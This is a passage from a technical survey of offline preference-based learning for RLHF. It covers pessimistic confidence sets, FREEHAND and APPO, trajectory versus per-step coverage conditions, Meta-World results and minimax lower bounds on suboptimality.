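The inequality is Jensen's. The left side can be much smaller because errors in different contexts may cancel. Suppose a policy's answers are 100 words longer than the reference policy's in half of the contexts and 100 words shorter in the other half. If the reward is linear in length, an error in the weight on length raises the estimate in one half by as much as it lowers it in the other. These errors cancel in the policy's average value, so no penalty is needed. A penalty on each response would still count the 100-word difference in every context.

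Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets*, explain the difference in terms of the worst case. Penalizing each response amounts to choosing a separate worst-case parameter for every context, as if people might dislike long answers to one question and short answers to the next. This is more cautious than necessary, because the same true parameter applies in every context.

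Xiong and colleagues show that penalizing average features also preserves the safety guarantee relative to a reference policy, if $v$ is that policy's average feature vector. The other method doesn't preserve the guarantee when the reference policy is random, because individual responses differ from the average, so even copying the reference policy incurs a penalty.

In return, the developer has to know the distribution of contexts. If users start asking different questions, the old average no longer applies. Li and colleagues note that penalizing each response is valid for any distribution. The optimization is also harder, because the best answer to one prompt depends on the policy's answers to all the others. With a penalty on each response, the learner can treat every prompt separately, and Xiong and colleagues point out that a developer can simply pass the reward minus the penalty to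 PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* gives the repeated optimization that pessimism requires as one reason to prefer greedy learning where it suffices.

With comparison data, penalizing each response also requires a separate reference for each prompt. Comparisons provide no information about the weights of features that describe only the prompt, such as its topic. Subtracting a reference policy's average features cancels these features on average over prompts, but a single vector $v$ does not cancel them for each prompt. The penalty then includes a large amount shared by every response to that prompt, which obscures the differences between responses that should affect the choice. Subtracting the features of a reference response to the same prompt removes this shared amount.

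The guarantee also depends on the shape of the confidence set. For numerical rewards, Li and colleagues replaced the ellipsoid with a box, which bounds the error along each axis separately. The resulting guarantee is never worse, apart from logarithmic factors, and can be better by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$ (64 for 4,096 features) when the comparator depends on only a few directions. This improvement depends on the choice of axes, and rotating the features can remove it.

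### Why the formula does not carry over to neural networks

The formula for $\hat J$ requires the features to stay fixed while the learner fits $\theta$. The worst case is then the minimum of a linear function over an ellipsoid, which has an exact solution. For the final layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, $M$ has about 17 million entries, which a computer can easily store and invert.

When developers train the whole network, each update changes $\phi$, which changes the feature differences in the log and the features of every policy. The log may then barely cover a direction that it covered well under the old features. The reward is also no longer linear in the parameters, so the set of plausible reward functions need not be an ellipsoid, and finding the worst one is a difficult optimization problem.

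Zhu and colleagues extended their estimation bound to nonlinear rewards by replacing the features with the gradient of the reward at the true parameter. If the reward is at most $\alpha_0$ in size, its gradient at most $\alpha_1$ and its matrix of second derivatives at most $\alpha_2$, Theorem A.2 bounds the error by

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\Big(\lambda+\frac{\alpha_2}{\gamma}+\alpha_1\alpha_2B\Big)B^2}.$$

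The terms with $\alpha_2$ do not shrink as the log grows. For $\alpha_0=\alpha_1=B=1$ and $\alpha_2=0.01$, they alone make the bound about $0.32\,C$. The learner also has no access to the true parameter, where it should evaluate the gradient. And $d$ now counts all the trained parameters. InstructGPT's reward model has 6 billion, so $M$ would have $3.6\times10^{19}$ entries. The first term is useless as well, because $d$ is far larger than the number of comparisons.

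A developer could train the network, freeze it, and apply the formula to the last layer. However, the proof of the estimation bound treats the features as fixed before the labels are observed, which is false if the same labels were used to train them. Training the features on one half of the log and fitting the last layer on the other half would fix this, but the proof would still require the true reward to be linear in the learned features. The paper lists valid confidence bounds for slowly changing features as an open problem.

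In 2024, Zhu and colleagues concluded that pessimistic maximum likelihood is impractical with neural networks because rewards are unbounded and confidence intervals take too much computation. Their 2023 paper had suggested approximations, including Conservative Q-Learning, an offline method that lowers the estimated values of choices with little support in the data. It also suggested a regularization term that keeps the policy close to the original model, which the InstructGPT team was already using.

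## General reward classes and comparisons of whole trajectories (2023 to 2026)

Zhu and colleagues' ellipsoid requires fixed features and a linear reward. Zhan and colleagues replaced it with the set of all reward functions that fit the log almost as well as the best one. This works in principle for any class of reward functions, including neural networks. Their method also handles multi-step tasks, such as conversations or robot movements, in which people compare complete attempts.

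### Trajectories and transitions

A task of $H$ steps starts in a *state* $s_1$. At each step $h$, the policy chooses an *action* $a_h$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{h+1}$. The *transition model* $P_h(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)$ gives the probability of each next state. A *trajectory* is the full record $\tau=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)$. In a conversation, the action could be the assistant's reply, and the transition could be the user's next message. With $H=1$, a trajectory is a context and a response.

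Each logged comparison now consists of two trajectories and the rater's choice between them. The choice depends on the difference between the trajectories' rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward of a trajectory is the sum of a reward for each step. Zhan and colleagues allow it to be any function $r^*(\tau)$ with values between 0 and $r_{\max}$, such as one that indicates whether a conversation solved the user's problem. The best action may then depend on everything that happened earlier, so they let policies use the whole history. When the reward is a sum over steps, an optimal policy can be *Markov*, meaning that it uses only the current state.

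### FREEHAND

The algorithm, called FREEHAND, first computes the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat r$ in a class $\mathcal R$ of reward functions. It then keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood $\ell$ is within $\zeta$ of the maximum, and picks the policy with the best worst-case advantage over the reference distribution $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal R_{\mathcal D}=\{r\in\mathcal R:\ \ell(r)\ge\ell(\hat r)-\zeta\},\qquad \hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{r\in\mathcal R_{\mathcal D}}\Big(J_r(\pi)-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Big).$$

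Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the value of $\pi$ if the reward is $r$.

Suppose that in the South African example the long answer won 73 of 100 comparisons against the bare name, and "Jacob Zuma" won its only comparison. For $\zeta=2$, the confidence set allows the long answer to be between 0.56 and 1.46 better than the bare name. "Jacob Zuma" could be anywhere from 1.86 worse than the bare name to the highest reward the class allows. With the bare name as the reference, FREEHAND picks the long answer, because its worst case is 0.56 rather than −1.86. The set is lopsided because a single win is evidence against low rewards but not against high ones, whereas an ellipsoid would have to extend equally far above and below the estimate.

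The slack $\zeta$ must be large enough for the set to contain the true reward. Suppose first that the class has $K$ members. Let $P_r(o_i)$ be the probability that $r$ assigns to the outcome $o_i$ of comparison $i$. For any fixed $r$,

$$\mathbb E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_r(o_i)}{P_{r^*}(o_i)}\right]=1,$$

because the outcomes follow $P_{r^*}$, so each factor averages to the sum of $P_r$ over the two possible outcomes. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds $K/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/K$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore, no member of the class beats the true reward by more than $\log(K/\delta)$ in log-likelihood, and $\zeta=\log(K/\delta)$ is enough.

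Most classes are infinite, so Zhan and colleagues count groups of similar reward functions instead. A *bracket* consists of a lower and an upper limit on the choice probabilities for every pair of trajectories. It has size $\epsilon$ if, for every pair, the gaps between the limits for the two outcomes add up to at most $\epsilon$. The *bracketing number* $\mathcal N(\epsilon)$ is the smallest number of such brackets that together contain every reward function in the class. With one unknown reward gap, the probability that the first trajectory wins lies between 0 and 1, and each bracket covers a range of $\epsilon/2$, so about 2,000 brackets suffice for $\epsilon=0.001$. With $d$ separate unknown gaps, the number is about $2000^d$, and its logarithm is about $7.6d$. For linear rewards, $\log\mathcal N(\epsilon)$ also grows in proportion to $d$, up to a logarithmic factor.

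The proof uses brackets of size $1/n$, whose upper limits add up to slightly more than 1. The excess multiplies the expected likelihood ratio by at most $(1+1/n)^n<e$, so the slack is a constant times $\log(\mathcal N(1/n)/\delta)$.

### What the guarantee says

Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^{\dagger})-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ c\;C(\mathcal R,\pi^{\dagger},\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N(1/n)/\delta)}{n}} .$$

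Here $c$ is a universal constant and $C(\mathcal R,\pi^{\dagger},\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the coverage coefficient for general reward classes, with trajectories in place of responses. The logarithm measures how many different reward functions the learner has to rule out from the data. The factor $\kappa=1/\gamma$ again grows with the reward range, and under Bradley–Terry it is $2+e^{r_{\max}}+e^{-r_{\max}}$. If each step can contribute a reward of at most 1, then $r_{\max}=H$ and $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the length of the task. The same exponential growth appears in Zhu and colleagues' extension to trajectories, which sums linear features over the steps.

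Every reward function in the confidence set fits the log well, so its choice probabilities on logged pairs must be close to the true ones. Dividing the bound on this difference by $\gamma$, the smallest slope of the logistic function, gives a bound on the error in reward gaps. The rest of the proof follows the earlier argument for linear rewards, with the general coverage coefficient in place of the linear one. In the linear case, the theorem recovers Zhu and colleagues' result up to logarithmic factors.

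Realizability, the assumption that the class contains the true reward, is essential. Without it, the confidence set can't contain the true reward either, and the worst case over the set is no longer a valid lower bound. Larger classes make realizability more plausible but increase the bracketing number. For a large neural network, a bound based on the parameter count is as uninformative as Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards.

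The safety guarantee relative to the reference also holds for trajectories, because the coverage coefficient and the whole bound are zero when the comparator is the reference. However, some policy must be able to reproduce the reference distribution. If one policy generated all the first trajectories in the pairs, their distribution is a safe choice. The distribution of preferred trajectories, which Liu and colleagues used for language models, may not be safe when transitions are random, because some of those trajectories may have won through lucky transitions, which a policy cannot control.

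### Learning the transitions too

So far the learner has known the transition model. This is realistic for text, where each action simply appends a token, but not for a robot or for the user's side of a conversation. Zhan and colleagues therefore extend FREEHAND by fitting the transition model to the logged trajectories and keeping every model whose likelihood is close to the best. The learner then takes the worst case over both reward functions and transition models. This adds a second term to the bound,

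$$H\,r_{\max}\,C_P\,\sqrt{\frac{c\log(H\mathcal N_P(1/n)/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal N_P$ is the largest bracketing number of the transition classes. The coefficient $C_P$ compares the error in next-state probabilities where the comparator goes with the error on the log. It does this one step at a time, so the log doesn't need to contain the comparator's complete trajectories for the learner to predict where its actions lead.

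The guarantee relative to the reference becomes weaker. When the comparator is the reference, the first term of the bound is still zero but the new term remains, so the learned policy can be worse than the reference by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

### Trajectory coverage and per-step coverage

Rewards for whole trajectories require more of the log. Let $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the same probability for the log. Write $d^{\pi}(\tau)$ and $\mu(\tau)$ for the probabilities of a whole trajectory. Then

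$$C_{\mathrm{st}}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)},\qquad C_{\mathrm{tr}}=\max_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi^{\dagger}}(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}$$

measure per-step coverage and trajectory coverage. $C_{\mathrm{st}}$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$, because the probability of a state and action is a sum over the trajectories that pass through them.

When the log records a reward for every step, per-step coverage is enough, since the learner can estimate each step's reward separately. With comparisons of whole trajectories, the general bound depends on $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tr}}}$ in the worst case, and $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ can be much larger than the per-step coefficient $C_{\mathrm{st}}$. Suppose the comparator always takes the same action, and the logging policy independently takes that action with probability $1/C$ at each of $H$ steps. Then $C_{\mathrm{st}}=C$ and $C_{\mathrm{tr}}=C^H$.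 For $C=2$ and 20 steps, the trajectory coefficient is about a million. Proposition 2 states this gap between $C$ and $C^H$, but its proof uses a more extreme example in which the log never contains the comparator's trajectory, so $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is infinite.

Theorem 2 shows that the difference can make learning impossible, even if the reward is a sum over steps. For any $C>1$ and any horizon of at least two steps, there are problems with $C_{\mathrm{st}}\le C$ in which every learner has an expected suboptimality of at least a constant times $\min\{C-1,1\}$, no matter how large the log is.

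The example behind the theorem can be described as a conversation in which an assistant answers two questions, each with either a short or a long answer. The user either gets a reward of 1 for every short answer and 0 for every long one, or the reverse. In half of the logged conversations the first answer is short and the second long, and in the other half the order is reversed.

| Conversation | Share of the log | Total if the user likes short answers | Total if the user likes long answers |
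|---|---|---|---|
| Short, long | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Long, short | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Short, short | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| Long, long | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Both kinds of answer appear half the time at each step, so $C_{\mathrm{st}}=2$. But every logged conversation has a total reward of 1 whatever the user likes, so the comparisons are coin flips and carry no information about the user's taste. For any policy, the losses in the two cases add up to 2, so the loss is at least 1 in one of them. If the log recorded a reward for each answer, a single conversation would reveal the user's taste.

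Zhan and colleagues conclude that learning from trajectory comparisons is intrinsically harder than learning from per-step rewards, and that trajectory coverage is necessary unless one makes additional assumptions. Their Theorem 3 gives a lower bound in terms of trajectory coverage.

### Guarantees that need only per-step coverage

Two later papers obtain guarantees from per-step coverage after all. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied logs with one total reward per trajectory. They fit per-step rewards whose sums match the logged totals, and show that the error in the estimated value of any policy is at most of order

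$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{st}}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C_{\mathrm{st}}$ refers to that policy and totals lie between 0 and 1. They extend this to Bradley–Terry comparisons. Their main results require coverage of every policy the learner might output, because they fix one estimated reward and then optimize it.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, June 2026) gives a pessimistic algorithm for learning from comparisons that needs coverage of only the best policy in the class. When each step's reward is between 0 and 1, its suboptimality is of order $H^2\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{st}}/n}$, leaving out constants that depend on how well comparisons reveal total rewards between 0 and $H$. These constants may be large for long tasks, for the same reason that $\kappa$ is.

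This does not contradict Theorem 2, where $C_{\mathrm{st}}=2$ and no amount of data helps. The reward is a sum over steps in both cases, but Ren and Xie assume that a single Markov policy produced the log. No Markov policy could have produced the log in the conversation example, because the length of the second answer depends on the length of the first, while the state records only which question the user is asking.

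The assumption enters through an inequality that relates errors on the log to errors on another policy. Let $g$ be the difference between an estimated per-step reward and the true one. Then

$$\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2\ \le\ H\,C_{\mathrm{st}}\;\mathbb E_{\mu}\Big[\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big].$$

If an estimate gets the totals of logged trajectories right, it also gets the value of $\pi$ nearly right. For a task with only one state at each step, the proof takes a few lines. A Markov policy then chooses its actions independently, so the variance $V$ of the total error on the log is the sum of the variances at the individual steps. At each step, switching from $\mu$ to $\pi$ changes the average error by at most $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{st}}-1}$ times that step's standard deviation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these changes add up to at most $\sqrt{H(C_{\mathrm{st}}-1)V}$.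 If $m$ is the average total error on the log, then

$$\Big(|m|+\sqrt{H(C_{\mathrm{st}}-1)V}\Big)^2\le\big(1+H(C_{\mathrm{st}}-1)\big)(m^2+V)\le H\,C_{\mathrm{st}}\,(m^2+V),$$

and $m^2+V$ is the mean squared total error on the log.

Without independence, errors at different steps can cancel in every logged trajectory. In the conversation example, let $g$ be the difference between the two possible tastes, which is $+1$ for a short answer and $-1$ for a long one. Its total is zero in every logged conversation but 2 in a conversation with two short answers, so the inequality fails. If the logging policy had chosen each length by an independent coin flip, a quarter of the conversations would contain two short answers and a quarter two long ones. Five out of eight pairs of conversations would then have different totals, and the comparisons would reveal what the user likes.

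A developer could violate the assumption without noticing by combining logs from several models or people. Suppose one assistant always gives a short answer followed by a long one, and another does the opposite. Each follows a Markov policy, but pooling their conversations in equal numbers produces exactly the log from the example.

Including the whole history in the state always makes the log Markov. But each final state then belongs to only one trajectory, so per-step coverage at the last step is the same as trajectory coverage. This happens in text generation when the state is the text so far. For language models, the newer results therefore improve on trajectory coverage only if a much shorter summary of the text determines both the reward and the logging policy's behaviour.

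The reward must also be a sum, or close to one. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step does, with a log that records each trajectory's outcome. Even with $C_{\mathrm{st}}\le2$ and deterministic transitions, there are 20-step tasks in which any learner needs more than 262,144 trajectories to bring its expected suboptimality below 1/8. Almost every logged trajectory fails, and the log doesn't show which step caused the failure.

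### Comparisons of single actions

Raters can also compare two actions at one point in a longer task, for example two next moves in a game. The usual model assumes that they judge an action by $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Under this model, they prefer $a$ to $a'$ with probability $\sigma(Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,a'))$. This is hard for raters, who have to imagine the best possible continuation.

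Zhu and colleagues showed that maximum likelihood can estimate a linear $Q^*$ from such comparisons, and that the greedy policy performs well if the log covers all directions well. They could not add pessimism, because a pessimistic learner needs a lower bound on what each policy $\pi$ would achieve given the actions $\pi$ itself would take later. The comparisons only provide bounds on $Q^*$, which assumes optimal later actions and so can overstate what $\pi$ would achieve.

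Comparisons reveal only differences between actions in the same state, so Zhan and colleagues estimate the *advantage* $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q^*(s,a')$, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. The learner then picks the action with the highest estimated advantage, without using a lower bound. Their guarantee requires a *soft margin*: under the optimal policy, the probability of reaching a state in which a given action is worse than the best by a positive amount less than $\alpha$ is at most $(\alpha/\alpha_0)^{\beta}$ for some constants $\alpha_0$ and $\beta$. A large $\beta$ means that near-ties are rare.

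The suboptimality is then of order $n^{-\beta/(\beta+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons at each step. This is $1/\sqrt n$ when $\beta=2$. If every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least a fixed amount, $\beta$ is infinite and the rate improves to $1/n$, because the learner makes no mistakes once its estimates are accurate enough. The bound also contains the number of actions as a factor.

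Greedy learning avoids the failures of earlier sections here because the coverage condition rules them out. The log must cover the states that the optimal policy visits, and in those states every available action must have a chance of being one of the two compared. A rare, overrated action therefore can't remain untested. With only one step, the states are the contexts, so the condition amounts to all-policy coverage. The result reduces the states that the log must cover, which matters in long tasks, but still requires coverage of every action in those states.

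Comparing actions also reduces the effect of a wide reward range, because the relevant constant depends on the largest advantage instead of the largest total reward. In a 20-step task with a total reward of up to 20, $\kappa$ is about 485 million for comparisons of trajectories. If no single mistake lowers the total reward by more than 2, the corresponding constant for comparisons of actions is about 9.5.

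### Replacing the confidence set with a game

For each candidate policy, FREEHAND finds the worst reward function in a set defined by a likelihood constraint, and it then searches over policies. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this is computationally hard in general. They suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty for poor fit and alternating gradient steps on the policy and the reward function, but they prove no guarantee for this version.

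Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a related method, APPO, and did prove one. They argue that simply adding the likelihood to the objective, without the right multiplier, does not guarantee efficient learning. In their version, a reward function $r$ tries to make the current policy look bad relative to the logging policy $\mu$, but pays for disagreeing with the maximum likelihood estimate on logged pairs:

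$$L(\pi)=\min_{r}\Big(J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(r,\hat r)\Big),\qquad \mathcal E(r,\hat r)=\mathbb E_{\tau,\tau'\sim\mu}\big|\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')-\Delta_{\hat r}(\tau,\tau')\big|,$$

where $\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')=r(\tau)-r(\tau')$. The learner looks for the policy with the highest $L(\pi)$.

To see why this is pessimistic, suppose the learner finds the exact maximum and $\lambda\ge C_{\mathrm{tr}}$. The true reward is one of the candidates for $r$, so $L(\hat\pi)$ is at most the true advantage of $\hat\pi$ over $\mu$ plus $\lambda\,\mathcal E(r^*,\hat r)$. For the comparator, switching from $\hat r$ to another reward function can lower the estimated advantage by at most $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ times their disagreement on the log, and the charge is at least that large. So $L(\pi^{\dagger})$ is at least the advantage that $\hat r$ assigns to $\pi^{\dagger}$, which is within $C_{\mathrm{tr}}\,\mathcal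 E(r^*,\hat r)$ of the true one. Since $L(\hat\pi)\ge L(\pi^{\dagger})$,

$$J(\pi^{\dagger})-J(\hat\pi)\le(C_{\mathrm{tr}}+\lambda)\,\mathcal E(r^*,\hat r).$$

The last factor is the average error of maximum likelihood on logged pairs, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

When transitions are unknown, evaluating a new policy normally requires running it. APPO avoids this by searching over value functions $f_h(s,a)$, which estimate the total reward from step $h$ onward. Each value function implies a reward for every step, equal to the value at that step minus the expected value at the next. A standard identity then expresses the new policy's advantage over the logging policy using only logged states. In each round, APPO lowers the value of the policy's actions relative to the logged ones, subject to the penalty for disagreement, and then shifts the policy toward actions whose value is still high.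 APPO outputs an average of the policies from all rounds.

To reach a suboptimality of $\epsilon$, APPO needs a number of labelled comparisons of order

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{tr}}^2\,\kappa^2H\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

plus a number of unlabelled trajectories that grows like $1/\epsilon^4$. Halving the suboptimality therefore takes four times as many labels and 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories, whereas FREEHAND needs only four times as many of both. Kang and Oh describe their label requirement as matching FREEHAND's. This is true for $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$, but in terms of the density ratio FREEHAND needs labels in proportion to $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$, and APPO in proportion to its square.

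Kang and Oh also cite Zhan and colleagues' lower bounds as evidence that trajectory coverage is essential. But Kang and Oh's setting has a single Markov logging policy and a reward that sums over steps, so the example in Theorem 2 can't arise there. Ren and Xie's algorithm alternates between nearly the same two steps as APPO, and its guarantee needs only per-step coverage.

Kang and Oh tested a practical version of APPO on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. A program labelled pairs of 25-step segments using the true reward, and declared a tie when their total rewards differed by 12.5 or less. The main baseline, MR, uses the same reward model but trains its policy with Implicit Q-Learning, a standard offline algorithm. The table gives success rates in percent with 1,000 comparisons, averaged over five runs. The last column shows results for Implicit Q-Learning with the true rewards.

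| Task | APPO | MR | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 59.0 | 8.5 | 88.3 |
| Button press with wall | 63.0 | 0.5 | 56.3 |
| Dial turn | 81.4 | 69.4 | 75.4 |
| Box close | 34.2 | 27.0 | 93.4 |
| Drawer open | 98.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Lever pull | 77.0 | 89.0 | 98.5 |
| Sweep into | 18.2 | 26.0 | 78.8 |
| Sweep | 17.4 | 87.5 | 98.3 |
| Average | 56.1 | 50.8 | 86.1 |

APPO's higher average comes entirely from the two button tasks, where MR almost always fails. On the other six tasks, MR averages 66% and APPO 54%. Across the 16 experiments, half with 500 comparisons and half with 1,000, each method beats the other eight times. Among the five methods tested, APPO's average rank is 2.1 and MR's is 2.3.

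These results show that a method derived from a pessimistic guarantee can compete with established ones. They are weaker evidence that pessimism about the reward improves performance. On two tasks APPO beats the policy trained on the true rewards, which must reflect differences between the learning algorithms other than how they handle reward errors. Implicit Q-Learning is also conservative about actions missing from the log, so MR is not a purely greedy baseline. The practical version of APPO departs from the theorem in several ways, including replacing the transition model with the next logged state and setting $\lambda$ by hand, since nobody knows $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ for a real log.

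## Limits that no offline method can beat (2023 to 2026)

The guarantees for pessimistic learners are upper bounds on how much they lose, so another method might still do much better with the same log. Ruling this out requires a lower bound, which shows that on some problems every method loses at least a certain amount because the log contains too little information.

The usual form is a *minimax* lower bound:

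$$\inf_{\hat\pi}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb E_Q\big[J_Q(\pi^*)-J_Q(\hat\pi)\big]\ \ge\ \epsilon .$$

Here $\mathcal Q$ is a class of problems, $\pi^*$ is the best policy for problem $Q$, and $\hat\pi$ is any rule that turns a log into a policy. For any such rule, the expected suboptimality is about $\epsilon$ or more on some problem in the class. The rule may still do well on most of the others.

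The standard proof finds two problems that produce nearly the same logs but call for different policies, so no learner can do well on both. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ measures how much the logs differ. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the log's probability under one problem and its probability under the other. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, for any method of guessing which problem produced the log, the error probabilities under the two problems add up to at least $\tfrac12e^{-D}$. For $D=1$ the sum is at least 0.18, so one of them is at least 0.09.

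### Many decisions with little evidence for each

Zhu and colleagues applied this method to linear rewards in their Theorem 3.10. Their problems have $d/3$ equally likely contexts with three responses each. Every context comes in one of two versions:

| Response | Reward in version A | Reward in version B | Share of the context's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $1/d$ | $1/d+2\Delta$ | $2/\Lambda^2$, all against $a_3$ |
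| $a_2$ | $1/d+\Delta$ | $1/d+\Delta$ | $1-2/\Lambda^2$, all against $a_3$ |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | all |

The best response is $a_2$ in version A and $a_1$ in version B, by a margin of $\Delta$ in both cases. The number $\Lambda\ge2$ sets the coverage. As it grows, comparisons involving $a_1$ become rarer, and the best policy's linear coefficient can be larger, though never above $\Lambda$. (The reference vector here is zero, which amounts to measuring every reward from $a_3$.)

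The proof has three steps.

Choosing $a_1$ loses $\Delta$ in version A, and choosing $a_2$ loses $\Delta$ in version B. For any policy, the losses in the two versions add up to at least $\Delta$.

*The difference between the logs.* Only comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_3$ help to distinguish the versions, and each context has $6n/(d\Lambda^2)$ of them. The reward gap in these comparisons differs by $2\Delta$ between the versions, so each adds at most $(2\Delta)^2/8$ to the divergence. In total,

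$$D\ \le\ \frac{6n}{d\Lambda^2}\cdot\frac{\Delta^2}{2}=\frac{3n\Delta^2}{d\Lambda^2}.$$

Setting $\Delta=\Lambda\sqrt{d/(3n)}$ keeps $D$ at 1 or below.

*Adding up the contexts.* Assouad's lemma treats each context as a separate choice between two versions. Averaged over the versions, the expected loss in a context is at least $\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\cdot\tfrac12e^{-1}$. At least one combination of versions is as bad as the average, so for some problem in the family

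$$\mathbb E\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\ \ge\ \frac{\Delta}{4e}\ \approx\ 0.053\,\Lambda\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

Suppose there are 30 features, and therefore ten contexts, with $\Lambda=10$ and a million comparisons. Each context then has 100,000 comparisons, but only 2,000 involve $a_1$, and the rest contain no information about it. The margin $\Delta$ is about 0.032. Raters prefer $a_1$ to $a_3$ 50.8% of the time in version A and 52.4% in version B, a difference of only 1.4 standard errors in the observed win rate. Even a good rule will choose the wrong response in about 24% of contexts and lose about 0.0077 on average.

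With the number of features fixed, doubling $\Lambda$ quadruples the data needed. At $\Lambda=20$, the share of comparisons that involve $a_1$ falls from 2% to 0.5%, so it takes 4 million comparisons to get 2,000 useful ones per context. Doubling the number of features doubles the number of contexts and therefore the data needed.

The bound applies only to large logs. The theorem requires $n\ge Cd\Lambda^2$, but its proof also assumes $\Delta<1/(6d)$ to keep the parameter vector's length at most 1. That takes more than $12d^3\Lambda^2$ comparisons, or 32 million in the example. The assumption is stricter than necessary, since computing the length directly shows that on the order of $d^2\Lambda^2$ comparisons are enough, or about 250,000 in the example.

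### Comparison with the upper bound

For a coefficient of at most $\Lambda$, the guarantee for pessimistic maximum likelihood is of order

$$\frac{\Lambda}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

At a fixed error probability $\delta$, this matches the lower bound in coverage, number of features and number of comparisons, so no method can improve on the scaling with any of them across the whole class. A method may still do better on easier problems.

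Zhu and colleagues conclude that pessimistic maximum likelihood is optimal up to constant factors. This holds for a fixed range of rewards, because their hard problems have feature and parameter vectors no longer than 1. The factor $\gamma$ is then about 0.105, and the lower bound has no corresponding factor. Even in this favourable case, the upper bound in the example is about 0.55 for $\delta=0.05$ and $C=1$, roughly 190 times the lower bound, although no two rewards in a context differ by more than 0.1.

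### A lower bound in terms of density ratios

In their Theorem 3, Zhan and colleagues measure coverage by the largest ratio $C$ between the best policy's probabilities and the log's. For any $C>1$ and $N$ comparisons, every learner has a worst-case expected suboptimality of at least a constant times

$$\min\left\{C-1,\ \sqrt{\frac{C-1}{N}}\right\}.$$

The theorem holds for tasks of any length, including a single step. For longer tasks, the ratio is over whole trajectories because per-step coverage is not always enough.

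For $C\ge2$, the proof needs only one context and two responses. One response has reward $\tfrac12$, and the other has either $\tfrac12+x$ or $\tfrac12-x$. Each member of a logged pair is drawn independently and is the uncertain response with probability $1/C$. With $C=100$ and 10,000 comparisons, most pairs compare the common response with itself, and only about 200 contain both responses. The proof sets $x\approx0.055$, so the uncertain response beats the common one either 51.4% or 48.6% of the time, and every learner loses at least 0.005 on average in one of the two cases.

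For $C$ between 1 and 2, the proof adds a second context in which the log always contains the best response, so the difficult choice comes up in only a fraction $C-1$ of contexts. At $C=1$ the bound is zero, as it should be, because a learner could imitate the log.

The upper bound for FREEHAND, the pessimistic algorithm for general reward classes, contains a coverage coefficient of at most $\sqrt C$, which does not go to zero at $C=1$. A sharper calculation removes this mismatch when both members of each pair come independently from one distribution $\mu$, which is also the reference. With one context, let $f=r^*-r$ be the error of a candidate reward and $w=\pi^*/\mu$ the density ratio. Since $w$ averages 1 under $\mu$ and never exceeds $C$,

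$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[f]-\mathbb E_\mu[f]=\mathbb E_\mu\big[(w-1)(f-\mathbb E_\mu f)\big]\ \le\ \sqrt{C-1}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_\mu(f)} .$$

The root-mean-square error on logged pairs is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu(f)}$, so the coefficient is at most $\sqrt{(C-1)/2}$. For large logs, the two bounds then depend on $C$ and $N$ in the same way, but they still differ in how they depend on the reward class. The lower bound uses only two candidate rewards, so it does not show that the loss must grow with the bracketing number.

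### Logs sampled from the base policy

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, proved a lower bound for learners whose comparisons all come from the base policy $\pi_0$, the model before preference training. Their target is the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta} .$$

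They measure how far the learned policy is from this target, not how much reward it loses. Their hard problems have one context and $d$ responses, and a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives response $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. The absolute differences between the base policy's parameters and the target's sum to at most $R$. The coverage factor $C(R)$, which is of order $e^R$, compares how much responses vary under the target with how much they vary under the worst policy within this distance.

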